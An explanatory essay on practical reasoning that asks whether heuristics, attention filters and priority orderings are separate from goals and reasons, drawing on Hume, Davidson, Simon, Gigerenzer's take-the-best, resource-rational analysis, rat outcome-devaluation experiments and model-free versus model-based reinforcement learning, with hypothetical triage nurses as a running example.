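# Heuristics, attention patterns and priorities in practical reasoning, and whether they are separate from goals and reasons

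## Goals, reasons, and the dispositions that might lie beside them

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do, such as whether to take an umbrella, rather than about what to believe, such as whether it will rain. When it goes well, it ends in an intention or an act. Philosophers have studied it since Plato and Aristotle, and most modern accounts start from the agent's goals and the reasons for and against different ways of achieving them. But people also act on rules of thumb, trained attention and settled priorities, most of which they never decided to adopt. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether these dispositions are separate from goals, beliefs and reasons or are just forms of them.

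Deliberation is weighing considerations for and against options in order to decide. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) is a joke that is funny but will embarrass someone. The humor counts in favor of telling it, and the embarrassment counts against. If the embarrassment matters more, a person who deliberates well keeps quiet because of it. People do not always act on the conclusions they reach. In an example from the same encyclopedia's *Practical Reason*, someone reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they should go back to work on a conference paper.

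### Reasons for acting

The word "reason" has several senses that are easily confused. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is the consideration on which an agent acted. Suppose a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it, and if she acted on that consideration, it is also her motivating reason. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. Her motivating reason would not count in favour of the tax, although the reduction in child obesity would still be a normative reason for it.

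Shakespeare's Othello shows why explanatory reasons need their own category. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She has not, so her infidelity cannot count in favour of anything, and it would hardly favour murder even if it were real. The fact that he believes she was unfaithful explains the killing, but he broods on Desdemona, not on his own belief. So a fact can explain an action without favouring it, and without being anything the agent had in mind.

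In this usage, a motivating reason is the consideration a person acts on, so goals motivate without being motivating reasons. A gardener's goal of growing vegetables moves her to dig today, but her motivating reason is something like the fact that the frost is over.

### The belief–desire model and instrumentalism

The classic account of how goals and beliefs together produce action comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*. He argued that reasoning only discovers how ideas relate and what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay a debt, and if he cared about nothing the sum would buy or settle, the arithmetic wouldn't move him to act. The prospect of pleasure or pain motivates him, and reasoning directs that motive towards whatever will bring the pleasure or avert the pain.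 Hume therefore called reason "the slave of the passions".

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave this picture its standard modern form, the belief–desire model, in a 1963 paper that opens his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that this action is of that kind. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. Davidson called such a pair the agent's primary reason. He argued that to understand how any reason explains an action, we must see how to construct such a pair, and that the pair causes the action.

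Davidson argues for the causal claim by pointing out that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason. Suppose a man vacuums early in the morning. He has no time later, and he also knows that the noise will annoy a neighbour he dislikes. He sees both as reasons to vacuum, but he may have acted on only one of them. Explaining why the act looked sensible to him doesn't show which one. Davidson holds that the "because" in "he did it because he had no time later" is causal.

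Davidson's category of pro attitudes is extremely wide. It includes urges, moral views, economic prejudices, social conventions and lifelong traits such as a taste for loud company, so long as one can read them as attitudes towards actions of some kind. His model of how to explain action does not depend on his further view that reasons are mental states. Most philosophers now reject that view, partly because of cases like Othello's, but many of them can still agree that a desire and a belief explain what Othello did.

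*Instrumentalism* (Fehige 2001) defines instrumentalism as the doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends cannot. On this view, reasoning finds means to ends that it has to take as given. Hume put the point strongly, holding that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger. A more generous version lets an agent criticise an end, but only in light of their other ends, so a wish for leisure can give way to a career that matters more to them.

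Candace Vogler, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* discusses, regards instrumentalism as the default view in contemporary philosophy, despite decades of attempted refutations. One objection is that "take the means to your ends" is itself a norm that binds people whether or not they want to comply, so instrumentalists who distrust such norms seem to rely on one. Another is that if the norm gives people reasons, they could create reasons for themselves just by adopting worthless ends. A common reply to the second objection weakens the norm to a demand for coherence, which people can meet by either taking the means or giving up the end. This prevents them from creating reasons that way, but the weaker norm still doesn't come from anyone's desires.

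An instrumentalist would naturally treat a rule of thumb or a way of paying attention as a means to the agent's ends. It is good if it serves those ends, and a rational agent should drop it if it doesn't. Whether people's dispositions behave like means in this way is partly a question of fact.

### What makes something a goal

Judging whether a disposition is something other than a goal requires some idea of what goals are. Here, a goal is a represented outcome that an agent pursues and combines with its beliefs to choose what to do. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) identify two distinguishing features of goals.

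One feature of goals is that they control rational behaviour. A person whose goal is to run the Boston marathon plans her training, eats properly, does not skip practice, and turns up on the day. The goal leads her to do what makes success likely and avoid what doesn't, and it can override her other tendencies. Abel and Ho contrast this with desires, which may never affect behaviour, and habits, which may not be rational.

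The other mark of goals is that they combine with each other and with new knowledge. If a runner wants to run a marathon and also wants to avoid injury, she can form the new goal of running it uninjured, so she still goes on practice runs but lengthens them gradually. If she then learns that regular stretching prevents injury, she starts stretching without having to be trained by repetition. Psychologists use this flexibility to tell goals from habits in animals, by making a reward worthless and watching whether the animal still works for it.

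It would be natural to suppose that if goals combine, the behaviours that serve them combine as well. Abel and Ho show that they don't, with a rat and three pieces of cheese. Under goal A the rat wants the big cheese and a small blue one; under goal B it wants the big cheese and a small pink one. Each goal has its own best route, bending past the small piece on the way to the big one. Now average the two routes. The bends cancel, and the rat may walk straight to the big cheese and collect neither small piece. But a rat that first joins the goals, so that it wants all three pieces, and only then works out a route will pick up both small pieces on its way. Write best(G) for the best behaviour under goal G, and ⊕ for combination, and the point is that

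best(A) ⊕ best(B) ≠ best(A ⊕ B).

So two sound ways of behaving can combine into a bad one. An agent that stores only routes cannot tell what went wrong, because it has no record of what the routes were for. This is a reason to expect that dispositions to behave respond to change differently from goals. It does not prove that they differ in kind, and Abel and Ho do not present the two marks as necessary and sufficient for being a goal.

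### Two nurses

Triage nurses sort emergency department patients by how urgently each one needs a doctor. Okafor and Lindqvist are two hypothetical triage nurses on the same night shift. Both want to keep anyone from being harmed by waiting. They trained together and would answer any question about what a symptom means, or how likely it is to turn serious, the same way. So they have the same goals and beliefs when the shift begins.

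They work differently all the same. Okafor counts a patient's breaths before anything else, and if the rate is normal and the patient can talk in full sentences she sends them to sit down. Lindqvist opens with a question, what has changed since this morning, and goes by the answer. Each is using a heuristic, or rule of thumb: a simple procedure for judging or choosing that ignores some of the available information. (With forty people in the waiting room, nobody could use all of it.)

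They also notice different things. A man of sixty has come in with what he calls indigestion and is sitting quietly by the door. Okafor, crossing the room, sees that his skin is grey and damp. Lindqvist misses that, but she overhears his daughter remark that he never sits still this long. An agent's perceptual filter determines which features of a situation she notices before deliberating, and salience is the degree to which something draws her attention. Skin colour is salient to Okafor, and relatives' remarks are salient to Lindqvist. Camp and Flores, in *That's All You Really Are*, describe a related notion, the perspective, as an open-ended disposition to notice, respond and evaluate. It is broader than a filter because it includes what a person makes of what she notices.

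Okafor and Lindqvist also have different priorities. When two patients look equally urgent, Okafor takes the one she is less sure about and Lindqvist takes the one who has waited longer. When the telephone rings during an assessment, Okafor lets it ring and Lindqvist answers it. Each has a priority ordering, a ranking of which considerations come first when they conflict or compete for attention.

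Any of these differences could be due to habit, but none has to be. A habit is a disposition, acquired by repetition, to do a certain thing in a certain situation without deliberating about it. Lindqvist may instead have thought hard about her opening question, and may think about it again every night.

A defender of the belief–desire model can object that the nurses no longer share all their beliefs once Okafor has seen the man by the door. She believes that he is grey, and Lindqvist has no view on it, so the model can explain what each nurse does next by what she wants and what she *now* believes. This is right, but it doesn't explain why two people with the same training and the same aims formed different beliefs in the same room. The obvious explanation mentions the filter. The dispute about reduction is over whether some desire or older belief lies behind that filter.

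### Three tests for a separate layer

If heuristics, filters and priority orderings form a separate layer, they should differ from goals in more than how we casually describe them. Three tests help make this idea more specific.

Independent variation is the test of whether a disposition can differ while goals and beliefs stay the same. The nurses pass it, but only by stipulation. *Salience Perspectives*, a Cambridge thesis on how people organise what is in their minds, gives a more realistic example, in which two newspaper articles contain the same information about a person but headline different parts of it. Their readers could end up with the same facts and a very different sense of which ones matter. Abel and Ho give a more everyday example of a driver who knows every bike path in town but leaves them all out when planning a route by car. What a person knows therefore does not by itself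 determine what she reasons with.

Whether these dispositions are separate from goals depends a good deal on how finely one counts goals. Eating out less and cooking at home more come to nearly the same thing, but Abel and Ho point out that the second is easier to plan from, because one can start by thinking of a single dish. Similarly, Okafor may think of her goal as missing nobody, and Lindqvist may think of hers as keeping nobody waiting. If those are two goals, the variation between the nurses was never independent of their goals. Davidson's broad notion of a pro attitude raises the same difficulty, since Okafor's leaning towards doubtful cases might itself count as wanting to see them first. Defining a goal as a represented outcome keeps the test from being empty, but a defender of the belief–desire model could fairly object that the dispositions then count as separate partly because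 the definition is narrow.

The test of insensitivity to lost reasons is whether a disposition persists once the agent knows that the reason for it has gone. Desires for means are supposed to fail this test. Hume wrote that he might long for a fruit because he thought it delicious, "but whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases." A cook who has finished the salad might, by contrast, go on chopping nuts. Or suppose that Okafor spent years taking pulses by hand because the old monitors misread them. The hospital has replaced the monitors, and she knows this, but she still reaches for the patient's wrist. Before calling this persistence, one would want to check that she has no new reason, such as calming patients, and that she hasn't merely forgotten about the new monitors. The result will often be a matter of degree, since a disposition may fade over a week instead of vanishing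 at once.

The remaining test is whether a disposition counts in favour of an act or only explains it. A disposition belongs to a separate layer only if it has no justifying role of its own. "I always take the pulse by hand" explains why Okafor reaches for the wrist, but it does not count in favour of doing so. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is simply disposed to turn on radios and sees nothing to be said for doing it. The disposition explains his behaviour, but he does not seem to be acting for a reason.

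The words "of its own" are there because facts about a person's mind can sometimes be reasons. Someone convinced that the security services are following him may take that conviction as a reason to see a doctor. Similarly, the fact that Lindqvist tends to overlook quiet patients is a good reason for her to use a checklist, but it is not a reason for her to overlook them.

A disposition can pass one of these tests and fail another. Lindqvist's rule of taking the longest wait first varies independently of what the two nurses want and believe, but she would give it up if someone showed her that it put patients at greater risk, so it fails the insensitivity test. If the whole department had agreed on the rule and patients were relying on it, the rule would arguably also count in favour of calling the next person on the list, and so fail the test of justifying role. Okafor's hand on the wrist,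 the least thoughtful thing either nurse does, passes all three tests and is so far the best candidate for a separate layer.

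## Rules of thumb and the cost of thinking

The obvious reason the two nurses use rules of thumb is that thinking takes time. If that were the only reason, a rule of thumb might just be how a busy person pursues her goals.

Even small choices can involve too many options to compare. In an example from Thomason's *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning* (2016), a moderately sized menu and wine list offer a diner more than 400,000 possible meals. People find something reasonably good, weigh it against an alternative or two, and order. Keeping one's beliefs consistent is harder still. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak, whose work is discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, pointed out that 140 independent beliefs allow about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations of true and false, which a very fast computer would need 20 billion years to check. The belief–desire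 model leaves open how anyone with limited time gets from everything she wants and believes to one thing to do.

### Satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon described what the economics of his day required of a rational person. She had to put a value on every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently, and know what each option would lead to, or at least how probable each result was. Simon saw no evidence that people do, or could do, these calculations in complex choices. He proposed to study what is rational for an agent with limited knowledge and computing power, an approach he later called bounded rationality.

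Simon's main simplification was to replace the scale of values with a single line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory, which he called an aspiration level. Someone selling a house might set it at $15,000 and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon later called this procedure satisficing. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) explain in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* that the word is of Scottish origin and blends "sufficing" and "satisfying". The procedure also helps when options differ in several ways. A person comparing jobs can set one level for salary and another for climate, without having to decide how much salary a better climate is worth.

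Rules of thumb can greatly reduce the thinking a choice requires. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game can be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways. By looking for a clearly won position instead of the best possible move, he cut the number of lines he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each of the two positions he tried.

An aspiration level set too high would leave a person searching forever, so Simon allowed it to change. It rises when she finds satisfactory options easily and falls when she doesn't. She can also respond to failure by looking for options she hadn't considered, and Simon thought that more persistent agents would search more and lower their standards less.

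If the seller knew enough, she could calculate where her aspiration level ought to be. Simon showed that her best acceptance price on any day equals the price she can expect to get if she doesn't sell that day and sets her prices well afterwards. Suppose she receives one offer a day, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and has to sell by the third day. One works backwards:

- On day three she takes whatever comes, which on average is $15,000.
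- On day two she should therefore refuse $12,000. Her expected price from that point is (15,000 + 15,000 + 18,000) / 3 = $16,000, where the first 15,000 is what she can expect from refusing the low offer and waiting.
- On day one she should refuse anything below $16,000, so she sells only at $18,000.

In this calculation, the rule follows entirely from what she wants and believes. But the calculation requires almost complete information about future offers, and Simon did not think that real sellers have it. They start with a high price, watch what people offer, and adjust the price until they get an offer they accept. A seller like this also has a price that starts high and comes down, though she never calculates a probability.

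### Take-the-best

Satisficing is a way of choosing between options that turn up one after another. Gigerenzer and Goldstein studied a different task, judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which city has more inhabitants. Their heuristic, take-the-best, uses cues, which are yes-or-no facts that suggest an answer. For instance, having a football team in the top division suggests that a city is large.

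A person using take-the-best ranks the cues by validity, meaning how often each gives the right answer when it distinguishes the two things at all. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, write this as

v = R / (R + W),

where R is the number of right inferences from that cue alone and W the number of wrong ones. Among large German cities, when one city of a pair has a top-division team and the other hasn't, the one with the team is larger 87% of the time.

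If the person has heard of only one of the two cities, she picks that one. This rule can make ignorance useful. Suppose the familiar city is larger in 80% of such pairs, and people know nothing about the cities except which ones they have heard of. Someone who has heard of half the cities can use the rule on about half the pairs and must guess on the rest, so she gets about 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65% right. Someone who has heard of every city must guess on every pair, so she gets only 50% right.

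When she recognises both, she goes through these steps:

1. **Search rule.** Look at the most valid cue she hasn't yet tried.
2. **Stopping rule.** If one city has the feature and the other doesn't, or she doesn't know whether it does, stop. Otherwise go back to the search rule.
3. **Decision rule.** Choose the city that has the feature. If she has run out of cues, guess.

The same steps would work in a hospital. Suppose Okafor has to judge which of two patients, Amis and Boyd, is sicker. The numbers here are invented.

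| Cue | Validity | Amis | Boyd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast breathing | 0.90 | no | no |
| Clammy skin | 0.80 | yes | no |
| Over 65 | 0.70 | no | yes |
| Came by ambulance | 0.60 | no | yes |

Neither patient is breathing fast, so she moves on to their skin. Amis is clammy and Boyd isn't, so she judges that Amis is sicker without asking how old they are or how they arrived. Now suppose Lindqvist adds up the validities of all the cues each patient shows. Amis gets 0.80 and Boyd gets 0.70 + 0.60 = 1.30, so she puts Boyd first.

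Okafor's procedure is non-compensatory: no amount of lower-ranking evidence can outweigh the cue that decided the matter. Whether this is sensible depends on how informative the cues are. If their true weights were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, Amis would score 1/4 and Boyd 3/16, and the weighted sum would agree with take-the-best. Gigerenzer and colleagues state a theorem that take-the-best performs exactly as well as the weighted sum whenever each weight is larger than all the later ones put together. Defenders of take-the-best call this kind of fit between a heuristic and its environment ecological rationality, so a heuristic can be ecologically rational in one environment and foolish in another.

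### Fitting the past and predicting new cases

Gigerenzer and Goldstein first tested take-the-best on simulated people who knew varying amounts about 83 German cities. It gave the right answer 65.8% of the time, compared with 65.7% for multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weights every cue to fit the known cases as closely as possible. Take-the-best looked up about 6 of the 20 available facts for each pair of cities.

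A single list of cities doesn't prove much. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein repeated the contest on 20 sets of real data, covering things like house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall, homelessness and school drop-out rates. They fitted each method to part of the data and then tried it both on those cases and on cases it had not met. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Simple heuristics*, report the averages:

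| Method | Cues used | Right on known cases | Right on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Counting cues for and against | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| One cue, tried in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression did best on the cases the researchers had used to fit it, but take-the-best did best on new cases, which are usually the ones people need a rule of thumb for.

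The explanation is overfitting. Any sample contains accidents as well as real patterns, and a method with many adjustable weights will fit both. The accidents don't recur in the next sample, so the weights that captured them produce errors. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, use this to argue against the traditional view that heuristics save effort but sacrifice accuracy. A rigid method makes errors because its assumptions are too simple (bias), while a flexible one makes errors because it depends heavily on which cases happened to be in the sample (variance). When there are few cases to learn from, variance can cause more error than bias.

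Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a test in which researchers randomly split the German cities in half 100 times. They searched all possible orders of the nine cues for the one that gave the most right answers on one half. On the other half, that order did worse than simply ranking the cues by validity.

These results don't show that simple methods are best in general. Gigerenzer and colleagues also report that a Bayesian network, a much more elaborate method that estimates how the cues depend on one another, predicted slightly better than take-the-best across the same 20 problems. Regression also improves as the sample grows. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, by Parpart, Jones and Love, reanalysed the data on house prices and found that regression predicted worse than take-the-best with 20 cases to learn from, but better with 100. All of these comparisons were run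 on computers, so they show how well a person would do if she used take-the-best, but not whether anyone does.

### Heuristics as a source of error

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had made heuristics famous for the opposite reason, using them from the 1970s to explain why people make systematic mistakes. In their best-known example, people read a description of Linda, who is outspoken and cares about social justice. Many then judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She can't be, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge the probability by how closely Linda resembles the typical member of each group.

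Gigerenzer and Goldstein object that this research programme takes the laws of probability as its standard of good reasoning and counts any departure from them as an error. They would rather judge a procedure by how often it gets the right answer where people use it. The two approaches conflict less than this suggests, because a habit of judging by resemblance could work well most of the time and still go wrong about Linda, where the right answer follows from logic alone.

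If people kept following a rule of thumb after losing their reason for it, that would be a sign that the rule is a disposition separate from their reasons. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that people asked to compare the sizes of cities chose the one they recognised in about 90 to 100% of cases, even after learning facts about it that pointed the other way. But these people still had a reason to rely on recognition. In a pilot study with Chicago undergraduates, the German cities they had heard of were larger than the ones they hadn't in about 80% of comparisons, so recognition remained good evidence even when another cue disagreed. A better test would be to convince people that recognition no longer predicts size and see whether they still use it.

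### Resource-rational analysis

The strongest case for deriving heuristics from goals comes from Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*. They start from the idea that thinking uses up time and mental effort that a person could spend on something else. A good procedure is one that leads to good results after subtracting that cost. Leaving out some of their notation, the best heuristic h* is

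h* = argmax over h in H of { E[u(result) | h] − E[cost(h)] }.

H is the set of procedures that the person's brain can carry out, u is the value of the resulting judgement or decision, and E is an average weighted by probability. "Argmax" means the h for which the expression in braces is largest. The full version also includes the person's existing beliefs and her surroundings.

The figures from the 20 datasets can illustrate this. Suppose a right answer earns 100 points, a wrong one earns nothing, and looking up each cue subtracts c points. (This leaves out the work of calculating the regression weights, which would be considerable.) For cases like the known ones, take-the-best scores 75 − 2.4c on average and regression scores 77 − 7.7c. If c = 0.1, regression scores higher, by 76.2 to 74.8. If c = 1, take-the-best scores higher, by 72.6 to 69.3. The two are equal when c is about 0.38. So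 a person whose goal stays the same should use regression on a quiet night, when c is low, and take-the-best on a busy night, when c is high.

On new cases, take-the-best scores 71 − 2.4c and the alternative scores 68 − 7.7c, where c is the effort of looking up one cue. Take-the-best therefore does better even if looking things up takes no effort. This makes saving effort and avoiding overfitting separate arguments for a simple rule, and giving people more time to think would remove only the first.

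Lieder and Griffiths explain satisficing in the same way. In their example, a person facing seven gambles wants to win at least $5. She sees that every payoff of the second gamble is between $5.50 and $9.75, so she takes that gamble without looking at the other five. They cite the economist Andrew Caplin and colleagues, who showed that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is the best strategy for certain problems in which information is costly.

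Simon had already noted that if an agent could measure both the payoff and the cost of search, there would be an optimal degree of persistence. He set the idea aside because an agent generally doesn't know these costs and has no settled weights for comparing different kinds of payoff. Working them out would also take thought, and so would deciding how much thought to give it.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that people never have to solve the equation. They propose that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good procedures for most decisions, and that people use those. This answers Simon's objection for decisions where people get enough feedback to learn. It is a weaker answer for decisions that people make once or twice in a lifetime, or whose results they never find out. Lieder and Griffiths partly allow for this by judging a heuristic against the information that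 experience and evolution have supplied, and they don't expect people's heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational.

It is hard to say what would refute the theory. A researcher who finds that people depart from the predicted strategy is supposed to revise her assumptions about the problem, or about what people's minds can do and how much time and effort that takes, and try again. Lieder and Griffiths report that people judging whether more dots are moving left or right gather more evidence before answering than would earn them the most reward for their time. One could still call this optimal by supposing that people especially dislike being wrong. That may be true, but if researchers can add such an assumption whenever they need one, the claim that people think optimally tells us little about them. Lieder and Griffiths call the approach a methodological device and consider it too early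 to know how resource-rational people are.

### Learning which rule to use

If learning fits heuristics to goals, people should change their heuristics when the results change. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe an experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto (2002) that tested this. Participants played bank consultants deciding which of two companies was the safer borrower. They saw six facts about each company, such as its profitability and the qualifications of its staff. They got no feedback on the first 24 pairs. After that, the experimenters gave feedback arranged so that take-the-best was correct about 90% of the time for one group, and a weighted sum of all six facts was correct about as often for the other.

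Choices that agreed with take-the-best became more common in the group where that rule was rewarded, and less common in the group where the weighted sum was rewarded. Participants had the same goal throughout, to pick the safer borrower, and the same information available.

This may not be a change of heuristic. By the theorem on steeply falling weights, someone who adds up all six facts using such weights will make the same choices as someone who stops at the first difference. The participants may therefore have kept one procedure and revised their beliefs about which facts matter. To tell which happened, one would have to observe which facts people look up as well as what they choose.

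In *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection*, Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues (2014) avoided some of this difficulty by using strategies that are easier to tell apart. They studied people choosing between two methods of sorting a list, one better suited to short or nearly ordered lists and the other to long, jumbled ones. They propose that people learn to predict from a problem's features how well each method will work and how long it will take, and pick the one with the better balance. Participants quickly learned to choose adaptively.

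Both experiments count against treating heuristics in general as a separate layer, because the participants changed their approach once it stopped serving them. But they were learning a new task with quick feedback. Okafor has taken pulses by hand for years, so that habit may be harder to change.

### Heuristics as beliefs

Parpart and colleagues (2018) suggest another route to reduction, on which a heuristic resembles a belief. They start from ridge regression, a version of regression that chooses the weights w to minimise

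‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖².

The first term measures how badly the weights fit the known cases (X holds the cues and y the right answers), and the second penalises large weights. With θ = 0 this is ordinary regression. Raising θ has the same effect as strengthening a prior (a belief held before seeing any data) that the weights are close to zero.

Parpart and colleagues then assume that the person already knows which way each cue points, and they let the prior grow stronger without limit. All the weights shrink towards zero, but they also become proportionally more equal. Weights that would have been 0.8 and 0.4 might end up as 0.0101 and 0.0100. Shrinking all the weights together doesn't change which of two totals is larger, so the comparison becomes one with equal weights, which is the same as counting cues, a heuristic called tallying. Parpart and colleagues also prove a corresponding result for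 take-the-best.

This puts tallying at one end of a continuum, with something close to ordinary regression at the other. Parpart and colleagues tested the whole range on the same 20 datasets, and an intermediate model did best in every dataset at every sample size. They conclude that ignoring information is never ideal, and that heuristics do well because they act as strong assumptions that happen to suit the environment. Their analysis leaves out the time and effort that computing takes, so it is compatible with the view that a person in a hurry should use tallying.

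The proof identifies an assumption that would make tallying the right thing to do, but it doesn't follow that people who tally believe that all the cues matter about equally. The prior that reproduces tallying exactly is infinitely strong, so no amount of data about the cues' relative strength would change it, whereas beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence. A person who tallies out of habit, or because it's quick, may readily say that some cues matter more than others.

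### Serving a goal and belonging to it

Even if Lieder and Griffiths are right that people's heuristics are close to the best ones for their goals, the heuristics needn't be part of those goals. Three people selling houses, for example, might all refuse any offer under $15,000. Ana wants as much money as she can get and thinks $15,000 is a sensible price to hold out for. Ben wants only enough to clear a $15,000 debt. Carla fixed her price last year and still refuses anything lower, though she knows that the market has fallen since, that it is still falling, and that every week of waiting costs her money.

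On an ordinary day nobody could tell the three apart. But if a reliable friend tells them that a buyer will offer $25,000 tomorrow, Ana will turn down $16,000 today, whereas Ben may well take it. Ana's goal justifies her threshold, and she drops the threshold when it no longer serves that goal. Ben's threshold is part of his goal. Carla still has her threshold even though it no longer serves the goal it once did, so only hers passes the test of insensitivity to lost reasons.

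Even on the resource-rational account, goals alone don't determine heuristics. The formula also depends on which procedures a person can carry out and how much time and effort they take her. If Okafor counts quickly and Lindqvist is good at noticing what people leave out, the best rule may be different for each of them, even though they have the same goal and the same beliefs about symptoms. So heuristics can vary independently of goals even if goals justify them.

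A heuristic may also serve an end that isn't a goal of the person or animal using it. Todd and Gigerenzer discuss parent birds that return to the nest with one insect and must choose which chick to feed. A bird can choose by a single cue, such as weight or hunger. Todd and Gigerenzer found that single-cue rules lead to more total growth among the chicks than rules that combine all the cues to predict the best outcome. Evolution could favour such a rule because of the growth it produces, but the bird needn't represent its brood's total growth, so that growth needn't be one of its goals. If people inherit some of their heuristics, or pick them up in early childhood, those too may serve an end that the person using them has never had in mind.

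Heuristics like take-the-best don't seem to justify actions themselves. The reason to see Amis first is his clammy skin. Okafor's ranking of cues explains why she noticed his skin and looked no further, but it isn't another reason to see him first. If take-the-best has a good record with patients like these, that is a reason to use it, but it would be just as good a reason for a nurse who had never used it.

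## Experiments that separate habits from the pursuit of goals

Psychologists test whether dispositions outlast the reasons for them by giving an animal or a person a reason to do something, letting them practise it, and then taking the reason away.

### Outcome devaluation

The standard experiment is the outcome-devaluation test. An experimenter trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food, makes the food unattractive, and then sees whether the rat still presses. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes an influential version that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson ran in 1981. Rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. One group then ate pellets and received injections of lithium chloride, which made them ill. A control group had the pellets and the illness at separate times.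 Over several pairings, the first group began to eat fewer pellets, and when both groups returned to the lever, the first group pressed it less.

No pellets arrived during that last test, so the rats could not find out by trial and error that pressing now led to something disgusting. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that a rat pressing less under these conditions must know that the lever produces the pellets, and must use the pellets' current value in deciding whether to press. Such a rat is combining a goal with new knowledge, like Abel and Ho's marathon runner.

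More practice can make an action depend less on whether the animal still wants the reward. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* replots data from rats that pressed a lever until they had earned either 120 or 360 rewards. The experimenters then fed some of the rats until they no longer wanted the food. After 120 rewards, the full rats pressed less than the hungry ones from the start of the test. After 360 rewards, being full made little difference at first, although all the rats eventually slowed down because no food came. Psychologists call pressing goal-directed if it drops when the rat no longer wants the food, and habitual if it does not.

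A rat can respond to losing a reason only if it knows the reason is gone. In other experiments that Balleine and colleagues describe, rats pressed a lever for sucrose in a single session and then became ill. They pressed as much as healthy rats until the experimenters let them taste sucrose again, and then they pressed less. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, likewise found that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry. So a rat may keep pressing because it still expects to enjoy the food. That expectation doesn't easily explain the effect of practice, though, since the rats with 120 rewards and the rats with 360 had the same chance to learn what food is like on a full stomach.

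### Stored values and planning

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan explained the contrast between habits and the pursuit of goals with two methods from reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent can learn from rewards which actions to take. The "model-free" method stores an estimate of how much reward will eventually follow each action in each situation. The "model-based" method uses a model of the world to predict what each action will lead to, and works out the action's value when the agent needs to choose.

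In its simplest form, the rule for updating a stored value is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

Q(s, a) is the stored value of action a in situation s, r is the immediate reward, and max Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the best action in the next situation, s′. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between how good things now look and how good the agent expected them to be. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each error moves the stored value.

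A planner instead calculates

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′),

where T is the probability that the action leads to s′, and the sum runs over all the situations it might lead to. When the planner reaches the end of a chain of actions, it uses whatever the outcome is worth now.

Suppose a rat has to press a lever and then look in a food tray, where it finds a pellet worth 1. With α = 0.5 and both stored values starting at 0, they change as follows:

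| | Press lever | Look in tray |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 pellet | 0 | 0.5 |
| After 2 pellets | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After 3 pellets | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| After long training | 1 | 1 |
| After illness makes pellets worthless | 1 | 1 |
| After earning 1 worthless pellet | 1 | 0.5 |
| After earning 2 worthless pellets | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After earning 3 worthless pellets | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The first pellet raises only the value of looking in the tray, because pressing the lever hasn't yet led to anything the rat has learned to value. Decreases in value also spread backward, from the tray to the lever, through experience. When illness makes the pellets worthless, both stored values stay at 1, because the rat has neither pressed nor looked since. A planner that knows the pellets are worthless immediately works out that pressing is worth 0, because pressing leads to the tray and the tray leads to a worthless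 pellet.

A stored value also does not record what the reward was. The number 1 would be the same for sucrose, water or warmth, so it does not represent an outcome and is not a goal in the sense used here. An agent that relies on stored values can still change its behaviour through experience. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed as much as other rats when pressing produced no pellets, but less than the others once it produced pellets again.

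Daw and colleagues also asked why a brain would use both methods. Planning makes better use of limited experience, but each step of calculation can add errors. Using stored values takes little calculation but needs more experience. They proposed that the brain uses whichever method gives the less uncertain estimate for an action. In their simulations, the agent came to rely on stored values for lever pressing after long training, as the rats did. But it continued to plan when there were two actions with two different rewards, because it then had less experience of each. It also continued to plan the last step before the food, which takes less calculation. Experiments with rats show the same pattern, though the evidence about the last step is weaker.

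On this theory, both methods serve the same end, getting rewards. But the habit, like Carla's fixed price for her house, can persist after the reason for it no longer holds.

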